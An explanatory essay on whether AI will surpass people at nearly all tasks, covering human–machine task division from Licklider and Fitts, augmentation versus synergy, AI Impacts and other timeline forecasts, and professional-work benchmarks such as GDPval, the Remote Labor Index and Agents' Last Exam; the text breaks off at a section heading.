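# Whether AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks, and what that means for systems designed to work with people

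## The question and its terms

Designers of computer systems have long divided work between people and machines according to what each does better. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude while the pilot decides whether to divert. A program marks suspicious spots on an X-ray while a radiologist makes the diagnosis. This approach requires that people do some tasks better than machines. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do nearly every task better than people do, designers will have to redraw the division repeatedly and may eventually have no tasks left to give people.

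The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider addressed both parts of this question in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then regarded as their own, and he conceded the point to AI enthusiasts rather than argue about it. But he expected a fairly long interim first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances, and he wanted engineers to design for that interim. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

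Licklider based his case for partnership on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding papers, converting other people's measurements into comparable units and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that one man observing himself was a small sample, but the record suggested a way to divide the work. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle very rare situations. Computers would run the models, test the hypotheses against data and do the clerical work in between. They would also do as much diagnosis as they usefully could, in a secondary role. Licklider qualified the part about goals, saying that people would set them "at least in the early years".

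*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, identifies Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* as the conceptual origin of modern work on human–AI collaboration and describes his vision as a "co-equal partnership". Licklider's own division of labour was less equal, since people led and machines did the preparatory work. He insisted on distinguishing partnerships from systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not, in which operators did the remaining tasks.

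### Why lists of human strengths go out of date

Nine years before Licklider's paper, another group of psychologists tried to write the division down in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). Paul Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues for a US government board planning the future of air traffic control. It contains a list, in two independent columns, that engineers still call the Fitts list.

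| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
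| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than a literal reading of the list, which would have designers automate everything on the right and leave the rest to people. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also wanted designers to weigh money, training and boredom, because a person who only watches a machine tends to stop paying attention.

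The warning about future machines is more than routine scholarly caution, because the left-hand column, which lists what people do better, depends partly on what machines could not yet do. It includes inductive reasoning partly because nobody had built a machine capable of it. Nobody had built a machine that could exercise judgement either, and the group concluded that a system needs people who can judge to the degree that "we fail to reduce all operations to logical, pre-set procedures". Human abilities change slowly, but the limits of 1951 engineering have changed quickly, mostly as machines gained abilities. Once engineers build a machine that does a task better, the entry for that task is wrong, even though people have not changed. A new list would have the same weakness, even if it described current machines accurately.

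In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured this movement as computer performance rising slowly, like water, over a landscape of human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, because people are strongest at what long mattered for survival. The water had begun to flood the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. He thought that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

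Many readers know the picture from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's caption, which the web page *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, height stands for difficulty for computers, so the low ground floods first by definition. The order on Moravec's axis is instead a conjecture that machines will catch up last where people are strongest, and a machine that mastered conversation before it could prove theorems would count against it. Moravec's dates are also less certain than they look. He based them on estimates of how much computing power matches a brain and when that power would become cheap, but a computer can have enough power for a task before anyone has written a program that does it.

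The flood image is also misleading because water covers the ground completely, while people may still have a place in a task that a machine does better. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### Tasks, the boundary and design

A **task** is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as reading a chest X-ray for pneumonia. "Judgement" is hard to test because it is an ability, not a piece of work. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A doctor, for example, also takes histories, chooses treatments and breaks bad news. AI **outperforms** people at a task when it does the task better than skilled people do. This definition leaves out cost, so a program that read X-rays better than any doctor would meet it even if the program were too expensive to run. The survey terms "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" require machines to be both better and cheaper.

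The **boundary** separates the tasks that people do better from the tasks that machines do better at a given date. Fitts's list, for example, was an attempt to draw the boundary for 1951, using abilities instead of tasks.

**Human-complementary design** means designing AI to add to what people do instead of replacing them. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) contrast a "human-complementary" path with the one they saw AI taking, towards automation, the displacement of skilled labour and closer surveillance of workers. Licklider's partnership is an early example of human-complementary design. Whether a given system qualifies depends on what "add to" means, and the vocabulary for that is inconsistent.

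### What it can mean to complement people

Researchers who run experiments with human–AI teams often use "complementarity" to mean that a team performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Economists use the same word and related ones to describe effects on productivity and employment. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell call technologies with this kind of economic effect "augmentation". In *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025), a paper on the US federal workforce, augmentation means integrating AI with human intelligence to create synergy, while complementarity means enhancing people's capabilities without replacing their labour. MIT Sloan's *What is pro-worker AI?* uses both verbs in one definition: generative AI that "complements humans and augments their skills". A claim that a system complements people can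 therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under another.

An invented example shows how the meanings differ. A doctor reads 100 chest X-rays and gets 80 right. A diagnostic program reads the same 100 and gets 90 right. The doctor then reads them again with the program's answers in front of her, makes the final decisions herself, and gets 88 right.

This is **augmentation**: a person with AI does better than the person alone. It is not **synergy**, which requires a person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The two definitions follow Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put them into symbols, also with a clinician and an algorithm as their example. Let X be the patient's true condition, H the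 doctor's unaided judgement, A the program's judgement and F the final decision. Then:

- augmentation holds when Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X);
- synergy holds when, in addition, Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

If the program is more accurate than the doctor, any team that beats the program also beats the doctor. So when a machine outperforms people, synergy depends on whether the person and machine together outperform the machine alone.

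She can do so only where the program is wrong. Suppose that doctor and program are both right on 74 of the X-rays and both wrong on 4, that the program alone is right on 16, and that the doctor alone is right on 6. If she keeps the shared answer whenever they agree, the result depends on the 22 X-rays on which they disagree. If she always sides with the program, she gets 90 right. If she accepts its answer on 10 of the 16 where it is right and keeps her own on 4 of the 6 where she is right, she gets 88. If she does so on 15 and 5, she gets 94, and there is synergy. Her unaided skill and the program are the same in the last two cases, but in the second she is better at telling whose answer to trust.

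So a person can still improve the result on a task that machines do better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, uses the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks where a person and a machine do better together than either would alone and tasks where the stronger of the two does at least as well alone. This line also moves as machines improve, but it need not match the boundary between what people do better and what machines do better.

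Which standard matters depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires a doctor to decide, 88 correct readings per hundred is a clear gain on 80. If the hospital may let the program decide alone, the same 88 means two more wrong readings per hundred than the program would make by itself. The comparison also works only if the doctor and the program can each do the whole task alone, which is not true of every task worth doing together.

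An input is an **economic complement** to another when having more of it raises the other's monetary value, which neither standard measures. Better tools, for example, can raise the value of a worker's hour. Suppose the law requires the doctor's signature, and the program lets her get through 30 X-rays an hour instead of 10. Her hour is now worth more if the price of a reading falls by less than two thirds. That can happen at 88 correct readings, so the program can be an economic complement to the doctor without any synergy.

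The opposite can also happen. Suppose the doctor reaches 94 with the program, but so does a nurse with a few weeks' training. There is synergy, but the doctor's years of study have lost much of their market value. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, makes a similar objection to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), which defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. He argues that expertise normally commands a price because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability widely may well make it cheaper. The objection does not rule out achieving both synergy and more valuable expertise, but it shows that one does not guarantee the other.

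A small formula illustrates the economic sense. In a stylised example from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), technology and human labour carry equal weight and substitute poorly for each other, and better technology raises output from 10 to about 13.33. Those figures fit the production function Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/H) if program capacity (A) and the doctor's hours (H) both start at ten units and A then doubles. Before the doubling, an eleventh hour of the doctor's time would add about 0.48 units of output. Afterwards, it would add about 0.86, so the program has made her time more valuable.

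Now suppose the program can replace the doctor completely, so that Y = 0.5A + 0.5H. Doubling A raises the hospital's output from 10 to 15, a larger gain than in the previous case, but an eleventh hour of the doctor's work adds 0.5 whether or not A doubles.

### Claims that need separate evidence

People arguing about AI and work often treat three claims as one: that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks, that people will then add nothing to a team, and that their work will then have no value. The doctor's case shows why these claims must be kept separate. The program outperforms her in every version, yet in one she adds four correct readings per hundred. In the version where she makes the results slightly worse, a hospital may still pay for her hour because the law requires a signature or because patients want to hear the news from a person. It may also pay her if she has a comparative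 advantage, meaning that less other work goes undone when she reads the X-rays than when the program does.

A person's work can lose value even when the machine that takes it over is no better at it. A program that got only 78 readings right could still take the doctor's paid work if each reading cost a few cents.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To show that AI outperforms people, researchers have to compare it with skilled people on the same tasks, and for tasks that machines have not yet mastered they have only forecasts. This comparison cannot show whether people add anything to the machine's work. If a program scores 90 out of 100 and a doctor scores 80, the doctor might catch all ten of the program's errors or none of them. Researchers therefore also have to measure the two working together, on tasks where the machine is already stronger. Whether the work keeps its value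 is a question about wages, prices and what remains scarce once machine labour is cheap, which measurements of accuracy cannot answer.

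## What forecasters expect

Many of the dates in public debate about when AI will outperform people come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016 and, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), calls it the largest and longest-running of its kind. Over that period, the year by which researchers see an even chance of machines doing every task better than people has moved from 2061 to 2042. But the researchers also gave a second set of dates, more than half a century later, for what sounds like the same achievement.

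### How the AI Impacts surveys ask the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

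The instructions narrow the question considerably. Jury service doesn't count against high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because courts want human jurors however well a machine might weigh the evidence. A machine that hospitals refuse to buy still counts, because HLMI concerns what engineers could build. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

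Other respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation without help, "better and more cheaply than human workers". They received the same instructions about jurors and feasibility.

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Call that curve F₁(t) for the first respondent: the chance she gives of reaching the milestone by year t. The published forecast is the average of all the curves,

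F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. That year need not be one that many researchers believe in. If half of them were certain of HLMI by 2035 and the other half certain that it would not come before 2100, the average would reach 50 per cent in 2035 and stay there for 65 years.

Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents who were asked for years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and her co-authors do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

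| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent counts are for whole surveys, and fewer people saw each question. In 2023, 1,714 answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

The HLMI date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the following year, when the public first used ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average in that same year. Researchers expected most of those tasks within a decade, which left less room for the dates to fall, but the contrast may also mean that answers to the general question reflect the mood of the field more than any detailed view of what machines will do next.

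AI Impacts published its most recent survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies building the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

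Only around 10 per cent of invited researchers responded, so the respondents may have been mostly AI enthusiasts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation describes the topic only vaguely and that nearly everyone who starts the questionnaire finishes it. The one relevant imbalance she found in 2023 was that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

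### Two dates for nearly the same state

In the 2023 survey, the FAOL date is 69 years later than the HLMI date, which is hard to explain. Machines that did every task in an occupation better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay FAOL, but one task that is hard to automate would delay HLMI just as much. Differences between respondents are also unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts chose at random who saw which question.

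Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, and they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. But this would explain such a large gap only if many of them thought a very long interruption was likely.

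The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first may well have led them to give a later date for FAOL. The most common answers were computing and mathematical occupations, the category closest to the respondents' own work, with 91 responses.

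Respondents may also have associated "occupation" with a whole working day, including lifting objects and dealing with people, and "task" with something done at a screen. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, doubts that anyone could hold both dates as a considered view. Researchers would have to expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to go largely unused for generations. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. If both polls were right, superintelligent machines would exist for decades before anyone could build machines to do every human job. The polls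 had different respondents, so it's possible that nobody believed this, but the odd result suggests that the gap between the two dates comes mostly from the wording of the questions.

If so, neither date is a very reliable estimate of the year. Changing "task" to "occupation" moved the answer five times as far as the largest shift in the HLMI date between consecutive surveys. The HLMI date still gets most of the attention. AI Impacts first announced the 2022 HLMI date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), where it admitted that the figure "biasedly" left out the answers on FAOL.

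In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) argues against quoting a single median year. He pooled the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations and reported a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' answers more faithfully than a single year would, although we can't tell from the pooled answers which question came closer to what they believe.

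Changes in the forecasts between surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 18 years closer and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 66 years closer, which cut the gap between them from 104 years to 56. Researchers now expect general machine superiority sooner than they did. This does not show that they are right, and Grace says readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

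### What other forecasters are predicting

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each forecaster defines differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events. In the spring of 2026, it asked the panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. AGI here means AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median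 chance of 80 per cent, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it is not the year by which they see an even chance of AGI overall. An expert who held both median views would see an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a 50 per cent chance that it came by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would therefore be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent only in a later year, when the conditional chance had risen to 62.5 per cent.

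The question also asks what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what AI will be able to do. That distinction has led to a dispute before. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had misreported the answers to a question about other people's views.

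Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, defines general AI by lists of tests rather than by comparison with every profession. In July 2026, its forecast date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a long adversarial conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer questions across many academic subjects and write working code. The forecast date for "weakly general AI", which has easier tests and doesn't require building a car, was August 2028.

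The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches and passes human ability very quickly. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario followed its authors' modal forecast, the most likely course of events. The median forecast is the year by which the chance that the events have happened reaches one half. If forecasters allow for long delays, their median falls later than their mode, so they can set a scenario in 2027 without contradiction while thinking that its events will more likely than not happen later.

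Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, gave one of the earliest dates. In a post on 31 August 2026, he predicted, without giving a probability, that by the end of 2027 AI would reach "a superhuman level" at everything digital, meaning all work that does not involve "shaping atoms" (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Physical work | Date |
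|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Included | 50% by 2042, if science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Included | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | Mainly physical occupations excluded | Median 2050 among experts, if before 2100 |
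| Metaculus | One system passes a list of tests | One assembly test | October 2032 |
| Musk | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | Excluded | End of 2027 |

Some of these differences are about definitions. Musk's 2027 and the HLMI date of 2042 could both turn out right if robots took another 15 years to catch up with software. The Metaculus date is early partly because a system could pass every test on the list and still be worse than a good lawyer at law. With a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews in which 22.3 per cent of researchers said that AGI, defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. With only 103 respondents, the poll is weak evidence of what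 the field as a whole thinks, but the respondents were disagreeing about current systems, which they can all try, rather than about future ones.

Other differences remain after accounting for definitions. Musk's date and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are more than 20 years apart, even though both forecasts exclude physical work and "superhuman" is at least as high a standard as the 90th percentile. The panel may be slow to agree that AGI has arrived, which would explain some of the gap, but most of it looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

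HLMI is harder to reach than the institute's AGI because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave HLMI an earlier date than the institute's experts gave AGI in 2026. The definitions can't explain this, so either the two groups have different views of AI progress or, as with tasks and occupations, the wording of the questions accounts for much of the difference.

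### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of general machine superiority have already failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His claim, like the definition of HLMI, was about capability, and by 1985 it was plainly wrong. Simon knew the technology as well as anyone, so his error is a reason not to rely too heavily on the expertise of today's respondents.

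Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on risks to humanity, and it has since checked the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did significantly better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

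*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar result from forecasting contests run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated progress in 2023 and AI experts underestimated it even more. Surveyed experts had also thought that AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

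In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he scored his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened since.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
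| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Researchers in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so could take years, but Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

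Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On the kind of curve AI progress has followed, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a system with a low score can be closer to a high one than it seems. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both.

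AI company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18. Stretching Musk's 16 months in the same proportion would put superhuman digital work between the end of 2027 and late summer 2030. But Todd's rule comes from a short period of unusually fast progress, and nothing shows that it holds for a claim as broad as Musk's. *AI 2027* also did well. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its scenario.

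Several limitations slightly weaken this scorecard as evidence. Todd marked his own work, and some of the March 2025 statements he graded were too loose to count as formal forecasts. Most of the successes he lists are test scores and revenues, and a system can excel at mathematics problems with known answers without being better than professionals at the rest of their work. The errors also concern only one or two years of progress. People who were too cautious about 2026 may also be too cautious about 2042, but Simon's generation had also watched machines improve quickly and wrongly assumed that machines would master the remaining tasks at the same rate.

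Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now. The surveys cover when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, not when it will be adopted, so even with a correct date, employers and workers would not know when human jobs will change.

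## AI measured against professionals

Researchers can test what AI can already do by giving it the same assignments as professionals. Since 2025, three groups have done this with work from dozens of occupations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has taken all three tests. It matched or beat professionals on 85 per cent of the assignments in GDPval, completed 24 per cent of those in Agents' Last Exam, and delivered acceptable work on 6 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Quoting only one of these figures could make AI look either nearly ready to replace professionals or far behind them.

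### Three tests built from real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and estate agents. They come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of US economic output. These occupations have the largest total wages in their sectors among those in which at least 60 per cent of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

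Other professionals from the same occupation judged the results. They saw the request and unlabeled work from the AI and a human expert, then said which work they preferred. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work occasionally included the model's name.

The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the highest of the first scores, at 47.6 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

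Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the AI's score. Two equally good competitors who tied 14 per cent of the time would each score 57 per cent, not 50. But GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, had already passed 57 per cent by February 2026. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that it won 60 per cent of its comparisons and tied 14 per cent. It won more than twice as often as it lost, so AI already outperforms professionals on these tasks, as judged by these graders.

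The *Remote Labor Index* consists mostly of jobs that clients had already paid for. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They checked 550 projects and kept 240. These took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633. Many of the projects involve design, architecture, video or audio. One required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five product animations.

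In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94 per cent of the time. At first the best system completed 2.5 per cent of projects to this standard. The most common fault in the failed projects was poor quality, often work that looked childish or amateurish. The next most common was missing or unfinished parts.

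The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 has the latest top score, 15.8 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent, well ahead of the other models.

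Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built *Agents' Last Exam* to test AI agents, which are systems that use software to carry out work in many steps. They looked for work that a computer program could grade. More than 250 experts contributed, and many submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The researchers used the US government's classification of occupations to group digital work into 55 fields, and collected tasks from each one. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun said they built the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

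The grading programs compare the agent's files with an expert's finished work. Most tasks include a condition that the agent must meet before anything else counts. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a milling machine would make the tool collide with something, even if the rest is accurate. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. In the first results, GPT-5.5 did best, passing 24.0 per cent of tasks, reported in the news as "one in four". It passed 38.1 per cent of the easiest group and none of the hardest.

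Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has the newest results, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a pass rate of 45.9 per cent. The tasks have changed since the best pass rate was 24 per cent, so the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2 per cent of an earlier set of 147 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 42.6 per cent of the current 122. At least some of the apparent progress therefore comes from the new selection of tasks or from changes in how Astra was run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3 per cent, which matches Astra's average score with partial credit on the earlier set, not its pass rate.

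| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Freelancers' past projects | Experts' past projects and commissioned tasks |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Judge | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators | Mostly computer programs |
| Success | As good as or better than the expert's work | A client would accept it as at least equally good | Full credit |
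| Best first score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Newest best score | 84.9% | 15.8% | 45.9% (revised set) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 24.0% (original set) |

### Why the scores differ so much

Task length does not seem to explain why AI scores lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, although the Index has longer tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested AI on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that professionals expected to take one to two hours. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found that the best score on it was 30 per cent, compared with 74 per cent on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Current models can produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician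 can do quickly.

Differences in files and tools explain more of the gap between the benchmarks' results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and its prompts contain the information the AI needs. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with unrelated ones, and its tasks were refined to make them harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index requires images, sound and 3D models, which AI handles less well than text. Its early results may have understated what AI could do, because the AI systems had only an hour per project and little specialist software. The evaluators later allowed up to 24 hours and installed more than 30 professional applications.

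In Agents' Last Exam, about a third of the public tasks mainly require software with windows and menus, but most agents tried to avoid using it by writing code. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. This suggests that the agent lacked professional knowledge more than skill with software.

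How the work is graded also makes a large difference. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 earned 64.7 per cent of the available credit but passed only 38.1 per cent of the tasks. An employer who can easily fix the remaining mistakes may care more about the credit earned, while one who wants to send the work straight to a client needs the pass rate.

A lenient judge can also be fooled by work that looks good. One project in the Remote Labor Index requires a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader could see only by opening the model. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, although it ranked the models in roughly the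 right order.

None of these tests measures everything a professional does at work. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents each give the AI one fixed set of instructions and grade the result, so the AI doesn't have to work out what a client wants over several conversations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores would mean AI was taking over the execution of tasks, while people spent more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

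### How long a task AI can complete

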